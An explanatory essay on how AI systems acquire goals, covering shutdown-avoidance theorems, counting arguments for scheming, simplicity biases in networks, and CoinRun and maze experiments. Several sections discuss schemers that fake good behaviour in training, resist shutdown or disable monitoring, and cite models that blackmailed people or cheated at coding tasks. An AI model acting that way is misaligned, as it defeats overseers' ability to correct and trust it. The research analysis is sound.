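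The fraction n/(n + 1) is a proportion of the goals in the set. It becomes a probability only because of the assumption about how training draws from them, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifications. The proof would also work under a slightly weaker assumption, that swapping the values of two new states leaves a goal just as likely as before. That is still a strong assumption, because it means that nothing the agent learned in training affects which new states it values. Under this assumption, even an agent that had accepted shutdown throughout training would probably refuse it here, if this final state was new to it.

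The paper also assumes that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it trained in. Under these assumptions, training contributes almost nothing to the result. An untrained agent that planned equally well, with values drawn in the same symmetrical way, would avoid shutdown just as often. The swap also seems to require that no action the agent passed up in training would have led to one of the new states, a condition the paper doesn't list. Otherwise, moving a high value to that state could make the passed-up action the best one, and the new goal would no longer fit the training.

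*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as analytic rather than experimental, and says that it replaces an idealisation about optimality with one about compatibility with training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that theorems on power-seeking give only limited support to Nick Bostrom's original claim, that power helps with a wide range of goals, if they rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or its environment. The theorem is best read as a conditional claim that an agent will probably resist shutdown if training leaves its values in new situations symmetrical, and it gives no reason to believe that training does this.

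### Many drives, one behaviour

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a similar conclusion without assuming that goals are drawn uniformly at random. The central claim of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that a mature AI will have complex preferences that nobody could realistically foresee, and that these are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", whatever the training method. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote this claim in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

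Their reason, given in the book's online supplement, is that there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to prefer moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would most likely end up with a collection of preferences that together result in a red barn. They describe the AI's visible behaviour as a balance among such drives, which depends on its intelligence and inputs. If the AI became smarter or gained control over its inputs, the same drives could produce completely different behaviour.

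Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" early humans to reproduce, and they did, but most people don't want as many children as possible. When sperm and egg banks made it possible to have hundreds of offspring, there was no rush to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offered, for one dollar, to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children. Genetically, that would be like having tens of thousands of children. Of the more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking this too seriously, partly because Yudkowsky's followers are not a representative sample.

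The evolution analogy is decent evidence that strong selection for one thing can produce creatures that want something else, but weaker evidence that what they want is arbitrary. Nearly everyone wants sex, sweet food and the approval of others, all of which plausibly helped their ancestors to reproduce. Human wants look more like a set of proxies for reproduction than a random sample of everything a creature could want.

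Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy altogether. They have a stake in the matter, since they first published their essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, to answer critics who say its work will destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains little information compared with the brain and none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly. They say evolution is more like designing a training algorithm that then trains its own network, and that it would be unsurprising for such a network to have quirks that couldn't be predicted from the designer's objective. They think a person's upbringing is a closer parallel, because someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

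Training does allow fine control over the weights, which evolution lacks. But this control helps only where the training signal distinguishes between goals, and in the main CoinRun experiment it never did. The upbringing example also assumes that the culture condemns lending in all the situations that matter.

In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness", and list cases in which language models blackmailed people, cheated at coding tasks or produced antisemitic tirades. Barnett and colleagues also answer that these are all distinctly human ways to behave badly. If training picked drives from a vast range regardless of the data, such familiar failures would be odd. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly respond that a model trained to imitate human text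 will sound human whatever drives it, but then the same list can't be good evidence for alien drives either.

### The counting argument for scheming

The most disputed argument for arbitrary goals concerns the "schemer", which Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines as an AI that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer has to know that it is in training and what training rewards. It also has to care about what happens after the "episode", the period over which training rewards or penalizes the results of its actions. And it has to believe that scoring well now will help it, or other AIs, gain power to pursue what it cares about. The first section called this deceptive alignment, an idea that Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out in its modern form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019).

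A schemer's goal need not have anything to do with its task. The CoinRun agents had to pursue something that led to the coin, or they would have earned no reward. But an AI that wanted to cover the planet in staples and one that wanted to save every beetle could both decide to do whatever their trainers wanted for the time being, and both would get full marks. The training signal would then be no guide at all to which of these goals an AI had. The counting argument builds on this in four steps, which Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote from Carlsmith:

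1. To get high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals that extend beyond the episode.
3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, training should be expected to select a schemer.

The first premise is true of an AI that pursues exactly what the reward specifies. It holds less strictly for agents like those in CoinRun, which Carlsmith would class as misgeneralized non-schemers, because several unintended goals can earn high reward without scheming.

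The second premise assumes that a schemer can do its tasks about as well as an AI that cares about them. Carlsmith doubts that this is guaranteed, because goals and abilities may not be cleanly separable. He imagines two people who work on a factory farm. One is an animal lover who wants to give the wages to animal charities, and the other enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably be worse at the job, however hard they try. Carlsmith also notes that training will penalise a long-term goal whenever it leads the AI to give up reward now, unless the AI is already scheming.

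Most of the dispute is about the last step, which turns a count into a probability. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight without some further story about why training wouldn't select a schemer. He admits that this is not especially principled. He puts the overall chance of scheming at about 25% and says this number comes from his gut.

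### The objection from indifference

Belrose and Pope attack that last step with a parody. A network that has learned a task properly must compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore "more" memorising networks than generalising ones, so training should nearly always produce a network that memorises.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit the 992 training examples. The share of them that would get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Real networks do learn to add, so this calculation, a much larger version of the one with 1,024 goals, gives the wrong answer.

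Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist in practice by deliberately training networks to score nearly perfectly on the training data but do badly on new data. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would give 50%, while an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%. The bad networks often had weights close to those of the good one, but ordinary training didn't produce them.

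Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The rule works for dice because manufacturers make them so that each side is equally likely to come up. Elsewhere, the probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. In the ten-situation example, the intended goal has a 0.1% chance if each list of choices counts as one outcome, but a 50% chance if the only outcomes are "intended" and "not intended".

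*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a forum post, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The probability that this line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how they choose it. It is 1/3 if they pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the line, and the post argues that the same is true of drawing a goal.

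The parody is a strong objection to giving every possible behaviour equal weight, but it doesn't show that networks learn the intended goal. The new addition problems were of the same kind as the old ones, and the CoinRun agents passed that sort of test too, as long as the coin stayed at the end. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test data that look fairly different. This finding is more relevant, but a close relationship across many tasks doesn't rule out complete failure when two goals have always called for the same behaviour in training.

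Belrose and Pope also question whether there are inner goals to count. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since either aim would have kept its ancestors fed. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise inner goal for evolution to have fixed, and that the frog is "aimed at the right things" for all practical purposes if it behaves the right way in all the situations it is likely to meet. This answer works for goals that never lead to different behaviour. But when someone moves the coin in CoinRun, the agent either goes for it or doesn't, whatever one thinks about inner goals.

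They conclude that scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't by itself justify such a low number. That would require evidence that training works against schemers, which the essay only sketches.

### Counting programs instead

In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and others defended a different count. They agreed that counting behaviours gives absurd results, but argued that one should count the programs, or settings of a network's weights, that produce each behaviour. A small invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that a learner's program is 20 bits long, each bit a 0 or a 1. A general rule that fits the training data takes up 8 bits, and the other 12 have no effect, so

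$$2^{12} = 4{,}096$$

different programs carry out the same rule. A table that memorises the training examples takes up 15 bits, and the remaining 5 decide what the program does with new inputs. That makes 2⁵ = 32 programs, each with a different behaviour. Someone who counts behaviours finds 32 that memorise against one that generalises. Someone who counts programs finds 4,096 that generalise against 32 that memorise.

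Weighting programs equally therefore weights behaviours very unequally, favouring those with a short description. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger measures simplicity in this way, by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Counting programs avoids the parody because it predicts that networks will generalise.

Defenders of the counting argument think it still predicts that models will learn the wrong goals. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay compares "the goal is helpfulness" with a long list that starts "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". There is no obvious reason why helpfulness should have a much shorter description than every other goal on the list. If a schemer could do well in training with any of these goals, far more programs would have one of the other goals than would have helpfulness.

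Another commenter objects that once some goals are given more weight than others, the number of possible goals no longer supports the argument. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. This commenter also asks why the argument doesn't rule out things that deep learning already does, such as producing assistants that follow instructions in other languages after instruction training in English. Defenders can answer that those are abilities rather than goals, or that today's assistants aren't capable of the kind of scheming the argument is about. The second answer makes the argument depend on the capability to scheme as well as on the number of possible goals.

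Nobody in the exchange actually counts the weight settings that would give a real network one goal or another, so *counting arguments in ai safety* allows that such arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems. When a commenter argued that only a vanishing fraction of possible weight settings could give a friendly superintelligence, the author replied that only a vanishing fraction of the possible sets of DNA for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection produces legs quite easily. The author thinks nobody really knows how hard it is to set up a training process that produces an AI that doesn't kill people.

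## The case that inductive biases determine learned goals

One view is that the training signal rules out most goals, and the learner's inductive biases then favour some of the remaining goals over others in a regular way that people can study. The main evidence that learned goals are not arbitrary comes from experiments on small networks. Researchers fill a network with random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. Some simple functions appear repeatedly, while nearly all possible functions never appear. Nobody has made a similar count of the weight settings that would give a large model one goal or another.

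### Prior weight and fit

Bayes' rule makes the view precise. Let g be a goal and D the training record. Let P(g) be the prior weight of g, meaning how likely the learner would be to end up with g if the record ruled nothing out. Then

$$P(g \mid D) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(g)}{\sum_{g' \text{ fits } D} P(g')} & \text{if } g \text{ fits } D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A goal that doesn't fit the record gets probability zero. Every other goal keeps its prior weight, scaled up so that the probabilities add to one. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, apply the same rule to the functions that networks compute. They point out that, for a fixed training set, the functions that fit differ in probability only because of the prior. By this rule, the original CoinRun levels did not change the odds between "get the coin" and "head right", because both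 goals fit every level.

Treating a goal as either fitting the reward or not is a simplification. The agent in the maze of keys and chests learned to value keys, which tracked the reward only roughly, so a fuller formula would give some weight to goals that nearly fit.

The prior has several sources. The network's architecture affects how many weight settings produce each function. Training starts from randomly drawn weights, and some draws are more common than others. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, can reach some solutions more easily than others. A language model that begins reinforcement learning has also already learned from a huge amount of text, so its tendencies at that point are the prior for the new stage.

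The formula does not by itself explain why an agent learned a particular goal. After watching a CoinRun agent run past the coin, anyone can say that "head right" must have had more prior weight. If the agent's behavior is the only evidence for that claim, "inductive bias" is what Parsons called a residual category, a name for whatever the reward leaves unexplained. To explain a learned goal, researchers have to measure the prior, or at least argue for it, without relying on the goal the agent learned.

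### The 1,024 goals with unequal weights

The ten untrained situations from the counting argument show how much difference a prior can make. Suppose designers want an agent to collect cups. In training, it always chooses between a red cup and a blue plate, and it gets a reward for taking the cup. In each of the ten new situations, it chooses between a red plate and a blue cup. An agent that goes by shape always takes the cup, and one that goes by colour always takes the plate. The other 1,022 goals are mixtures, such as taking the cup in the second and seventh situations and the plate in the rest.

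Now give each goal a weight of 2^−L, where L is the length of its description in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight. Let the colour rule take 3 bits and the shape rule 4. Let each mixture take 13, which is ten bits to list its choices and three to mark that a list follows. The weights are then

$$2^{-3} = 0.125, \qquad 2^{-4} = 0.0625, \qquad 1{,}022 \times 2^{-13} \approx 0.125$$

for colour, shape and all the mixtures together. Dividing each by their sum gives the middle column of the table. In the last column, each mixture takes 20 bits instead of 13.

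| Goal | Equal weights | Mixtures at 13 bits | Mixtures at 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.1% | 40% | 66% |
| Shape (intended) | 0.1% | 20% | 33% |
| The 1,022 mixtures together | 99.8% | 40% | 0.5% |

When each mixture takes 13 bits, colour is 1,024 times as likely as any single mixture, but all the mixtures together are about as likely as colour. At 20 bits, the bias nearly eliminates the 1,022 mixtures among the 1,024 goals, but the agent is still twice as likely to learn the wrong goal as the right one.

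A bias can therefore rule out most goals and still leave two plausible. The odds between colour and shape depend on a difference of one bit. If shape took ten bits more than colour, colour would be about a thousand times as likely, and the result would be nearly certain. To predict the learned goal, researchers need to show that networks are biased strongly enough to outweigh the large number of strange goals, and also work out which of the few simple goals the bias favours and by how much. They have much better evidence about the strange goals than about the choice between simple ones.

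### What random networks compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the link between a network's weights and the function it computes. Their smallest network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them.

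They then drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly never contain the same function twice. In fact, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, by which the second most common function appears half as often as the most common one, the third appears a third as often, and so on. For the function at rank r,

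$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

The most common function should therefore appear in about 1% of random networks. If the law holds for even the rarest functions, the most common function is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the rarest. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion networks is too small to measure how rare the rarest functions are.

The common functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, the researchers wrote out a function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and checked how well a standard compression method could shorten it. A function that always gives 0 compresses to almost nothing, while a patternless string hardly compresses at all. An earlier mathematical result, which applies to many kinds of mapping besides neural networks, puts a ceiling on the probability of a function f:

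$$P(f) \leq 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the length of the function's shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the mapping.

This resembles the weighting in the example with cups, but it is only an upper limit on how likely a function is. A function has to be simple to be common, but simplicity doesn't guarantee that it will be. Functions that come up in random sampling usually lie close to the limit, though only on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of two hardly shows. The bound can therefore explain why a network doesn't learn a complicated mixture of colour and shape, but not whether colour is twice as likely as shape or half as likely.

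Sampling random weights also helps with Bertrand's paradox, the problem that "a random line" has no definite meaning until someone says how to draw it. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compares the relationship between weights and functions to a choice of coordinates. Points drawn evenly in x and y spread out differently from points drawn evenly in angle and distance from the centre. A network's architecture fixes the coordinates, so drawing random weights gives each function a definite probability. Training also starts from random weights, which makes sampling them a more natural choice than giving every function or every goal equal probability.

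### Whether training keeps the bias

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time, rather than by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that this method is roughly equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit. If it is, the bias of random networks carries over to trained ones.

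Mingard and Valle-Pérez's 2020 paper tested that assumption. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They did this a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. Then they recorded its answers on 100 new images. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets of answers to those images, and the network was flexible enough to produce any of them.

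For comparison, Mingard and colleagues estimated how often each answer sheet would come from drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit the training images. Sampling this way is impractical, so they used a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of answer sheets accounted for 90% of the results under both training and the approximation. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong on average, against 1.61% for the approximation. The researchers also found strong correlations between the two methods on film reviews and pictures of clothing, and for several variants of gradient descent. They conclude that most of the bias is present before training starts, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings has only a second-order effect.

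The two methods typically gave the common answer sheets probabilities within a factor of ten of each other, which is very close on a scale of 10³⁰. But a difference of that size could still decide which goal an agent learns. If random weights favoured colour over shape by two to one, a factor of ten could raise those odds to twenty to one, or reverse them to five to one for shape. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that training picks with equal probability from everything that fits, but much weaker evidence about which of two simple goals an agent will learn.

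It also left open whether the simplicity bias or some other property of the networks made them perform well on new images. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias. In networks with tanh neurons, a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. They returned to functions of seven binary inputs and trained networks with a strong or a weakened bias on 64 of the 128 input combinations. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations.

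Both networks learned the training set perfectly. The strongly biased network did much better on the remaining combinations when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The experiment changed the spread of the starting weights and kept the task the same, so it is better evidence for the role of the bias than the earlier correlations.

The weakened bias was still enormous. The simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, yet random networks of this kind mostly computed complex ones, because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−αK, then the total probability at complexity K is proportional to

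$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When α = 1, the two effects cancel, and before training the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. When α is even slightly below 1, complex functions dominate. With α = 0.9, for example, functions of complexity 100 are together 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 0. Mingard and colleagues found that networks with the usual strong bias are close to this balance.

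The people who count goals are right that a large number of alternatives can outweigh a strong bias, as the mixtures did at 13 bits. But in the small networks that researchers have measured, the bias is normally strong enough to offset the number of alternatives.

The 2025 paper also used the prior to predict what training would produce. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of making no mistakes on m training examples. One that is wrong on 5% of inputs makes no mistakes on 64 examples about 4% of the time. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by a prior measured in untrained networks. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found in 1,000 runs, for several targets and training set sizes. Here, at least, inductive bias helps explain what training produces, because the researchers measured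 it separately and it predicted the outcome.

The calculation assumes that a function's mistakes can show up among the training examples. For "head right" on the original CoinRun levels, ε was zero, so only a low prior could have made it unlikely.

### Which proxies are likely to win

With the strong bias, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target. A proxy goal could arise in the same way, if a network learns a simpler rule than the one its designers intended and the two rules give the same results on the training examples.

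In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the later version of the CoinRun paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network's biases favour. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. In human evolution, for example, a taste for rich food is simpler to act on than a desire for many descendants, and people can satisfy it far more often.

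One of their maze experiments is a real counterpart to the example with cups. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between colour and shape. In 102 trials, it went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. A prior that favours colour can explain this result, but the reward can't, because going to yellow things and going to diagonal lines had earned exactly the same reward in training.

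One possible reason for such a prior is that a network can detect yellow from a single pixel but has to compare several to tell a line from a gem. However, if the agent had followed the shape, people could have explained that just as neatly. The idea that networks learn the features their biases favour fits any result unless someone has identified those features in advance.

Description length also doesn't easily explain the effect of density. "Collect keys" doesn't seem any shorter than "open chests", but an agent collects keys earlier and more often than it opens chests, so it may learn to value keys first. A single prior over an agent's goals may also be too simple, since the actor and the critic in CoinRun learned different goals from the same levels.

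Teney and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the bias. They trained small networks to output a number from pictures of handwritten digits, each next to a band of colour. In training, either the value of the digit or the intensity of the colour was enough to give the right answer. Recognising digits was the intended task, but reading the colour was simpler. They then tested which cue the networks had learned by using pictures where only one of the two still matched the answer.

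The researchers changed the inductive bias by multiplying the input to each neuron's activation function by a constant. The activation function is the fixed curve that turns a neuron's input into its output. For the curves they tested (tanh, Gaussian and sine), larger constants made untrained networks compute more complex functions. With small constants, the trained networks relied on colour. They recognised digits best with medium constants and got worse again with larger ones. So a change in the network can shift what it learns from an unintended rule towards the intended one, even when the training data stay the same and fit both rules. This supports the inductive-bias view more directly than the work on random networks, though the task was simple and the networks had only two layers.

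The result also shows that a bias towards simplicity doesn't necessarily favor what designers want. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that people should be suspicious when a hard problem seems to have a simple solution, because the solution probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in training. The paper's historical example is the Perceptron, a one-layer network that people once hoped would provide a general solution to computer vision. The paper suggests training a deliberately limited network on the same data. If even that network does well, the data probably contain a shortcut. If the goals people want AI systems to have are complicated, a strong bias towards simplicity would make the systems more likely to learn a simpler substitute.

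### Different motives for the same behaviour

For more capable systems, very different motives may fit the training record. In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which treats training as selecting among "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside an AI drives its actions. They used it to consider which patterns lead to behaviour that makes training keep them. A follow-up post by one of the two, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three such patterns. A fitness-seeker wants training to keep it, or wants something closely tied to that, such as reward. The second is the schemer of Carlsmith's counting argument. The third, a kludge, has a collection of drives that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that contains the expected answers to known tests.

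All three would behave the same way in training, including cheating whenever cheating earned reward, but they could behave very differently in use. A schemer might try to disable the systems people use to monitor it, whereas a kludge probably wouldn't carry out a skilled plan unlike anything it had done in training. We therefore can't tell which of the three an AI is by seeing it exploit its reward. The post compares this to the way people differ in how much they want status, risk or children. Selection favoured each of these motives in some of our ancestors, and today they lead to very different lives.

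The three patterns fit the record equally well, so only their prior weights in the formula can separate them, and the post doesn't estimate those weights. The considerations from the previous pages seem to conflict. Simplicity favours the schemer, because it can have one short goal and work out the rest by reasoning, while each extra drive lengthens a kludge's description. But each of a kludge's drives can earn reward early in training, before the AI can plan well enough to scheme, which favours the kludge. Nobody has shown how to weigh these considerations against each other.

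The model also leaves out some influences on motives. According to the follow-up post, the most important is the AI's own reflection on what it wants, which might be the main cause of its motives. The post also says culture is likely to matter, as it does for people, once AI systems can remember more, keep learning and communicate better with one another. If so, even a correct prior over the goals at the end of training would not predict what a system wants a year later.

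### Simple in what language?

In the example with cups, colour took 3 bits and shape took 4, but these lengths depend on the description language. A language with a short word for "cup" and a long one for "red" could reverse the numbers, and therefore the odds. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters for very long descriptions. But a translator can easily take up thousands of bits, and a difference of one bit was enough to make colour twice as likely as shape.

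The argument that "helpfulness" has no shorter a description than "aardvark" or "abacus" has the same problem, because it compares the goals as English words. The maze agent learned from pixels and rewards, not from English, and a goal that is short in English might require a complicated calculation on pixels. A language model has learned from a lot of English text, so words might be a better guide to what is simple for it, but that would also need evidence.

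Defenders of the inductive-bias view can reply that the network itself determines the language in which simplicity is measured. In the relevant sense, a function is simple for a network if a large share of the possible weight settings produce it. Researchers can therefore measure simplicity, at least in small networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several of the usual complexity measures correlated with a function's probability and with one another. But the measures differed in which patterns they could detect, and the researchers left open which best captures the regularities of the real world. Nobody measured how many weight settings make the maze agent pursue yellow and how many make it pursue diagonal lines.

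The answer could also depend on the architecture. Teney and colleagues examined random networks and found that not all of them were biased towards simple functions. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, almost always computed simple functions, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, and residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, also lowered complexity. With other activation functions, greater depth and larger weights sharply increased complexity. The team used frequency as one measure of complexity, and built a network with no bias towards low or high frequencies. Its random outputs looked like white noise, and it was useless in practice.

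Simplicity didn't fully explain the results either. On a modular arithmetic task, where the right answer flips back and forth as the inputs change, ReLU networks could learn the training examples perfectly on the harder versions but failed on new ones. Some other networks succeeded once the researchers tuned them towards greater complexity, but others still failed, and the researchers conclude that their measures miss part of how networks' biases differ. This makes goals harder to predict, because two networks could prefer the same level of complexity and still favour different goals.

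Most of this evidence comes from small classification networks. But Teney and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, tends to produce simple, repetitive sequences, and that changing its activation function changes how simple they are. This suggests the bias extends to the type of network behind today's language models, though an untrained model has no goals to examine. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity bias present before training. If so, effects that were second-order for handwritten digits could matter much more in the systems people worry about.

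Agents also differ from classifiers in that their actions affect what they see next in training. Suppose two agents start with the same prior in a building with rewards in both wings, and in their first few attempts one happens to turn left and the other right. The first gets better at finding rewards in the left wing, goes there more often, and may never learn what is in the right wing. The second does the opposite. The formula treats the training record as given, but each agent has partly produced its own record, so knowing their shared prior and the building's layout isn't enough to work out which goals will fit that record.

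## How far a richer training signal can fix the goal

If several goals fit the training data, designers can add situations in which those goals lead to different behaviour, and reward only the behaviour they intend. This often works in simple games, so at least some of the ambiguity about which goal is learned comes from missing data and not from a fixed property of learned goals. However, one counterexample is not enough, and some situations that would distinguish two goals may be impossible to include in training or to score correctly.

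### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the training levels for each. They counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this much rarer, and raising the share reduced it further. If these agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% was about 2,000.

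For comparison, the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Even the agents trained without relocated coins missed it less often than this estimate, which suggests that the coin slightly influenced where they went.

A maze experiment in which the agent, a mouse, had to find cheese gave a less encouraging result. In some training runs the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and in others it was at a random spot within a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer predicted the reward exactly. One possible explanation is that varying the cheese's position ruled out "go to the corner" but left a slightly better proxy goal, "go to the area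 near the corner, then look for cheese", which fits all of those training mazes.

### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training in which only a few levels separate the proxy goal from the intended one. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall clearly short of the best possible performance on the intended goal. A CoinRun level is distinguishing if the coin is halfway along, but not if it is at the end.

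Reinforcement learning normally tries to maximise expected value, which here means the average reward over the training levels. Real training stops somewhere short of the maximum. Let ε be the shortfall at which it may stop, let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the rewards so that the total for any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

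$$\text{average reward of the proxy policy} \;\geq\; \text{best possible average} - \alpha$$

If α is no larger than ε, this policy is good enough for training to stop. After training, the agent may meet distinguishing levels much more often. If they then make up a share β of its levels, and the proxy policy loses more than C on each, the policy loses more than βC on average.

This first theorem shows only that training could produce a policy that pursues the proxy. A policy that pursues the intended goal also passes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model the inductive bias that would determine which of the two training produces.

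The average can even favour the proxy, as an invented example with two mazes shows. The cheese is in the corner in maze A and somewhere else in maze B. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and 99% of its training takes place in maze A.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese, with some mistakes | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
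| Go to the cheese, without mistakes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that always finds the cheese has the highest average reward. But if the mouse is still clumsy at finding cheese and averages 0.97, going to the corner scores higher when maze B makes up less than 3% of training. If B makes up 90% of the mazes, the corner policy averages 0.1, while the clumsy cheese-seeker still averages 0.97.

### Minimising the largest regret

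The last column of the table measures regret, the difference between the best reward that any policy could get in a level and the reward that this policy gets. For a policy π in a level θ, with V for expected reward,

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimise their largest regret over all available levels, an objective called minimax expected regret. Under this objective, the corner policy ranks last in the table, because its regret of 1 in maze B counts in full no matter how rare that maze is.

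One way to pursue this objective is to add a second algorithm, the adversary, which picks the training levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary repeatedly picks maze B, where going to the corner earns nothing, so training pushes the mouse towards the cheese. If the mouse became worse at maze A, the adversary would switch back to A.

Picking the levels with the lowest reward would not work as well. Suppose a third maze has the cheese walled off. Every policy gets 0 there, so an adversary that minimises reward would choose it, and the mouse would learn nothing. An adversary that maximises regret would ignore this maze, because no policy could have done better and so the regret is also 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising reward, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the store of levels under most training mixtures, and the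 agents did badly even on ordinary mazes.

The paper's second theorem says that a policy within ε of the lowest possible largest regret will also come within ε of the best possible average in use, whatever mixture of the available levels it meets. The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level. The lowest possible largest regret is therefore zero.
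2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level.
3. Its average regret over any mixture of levels is then also at most ε.

These steps don't involve the proxy goal, so designers don't need to know which proxies exist. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best average on every possible mixture must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

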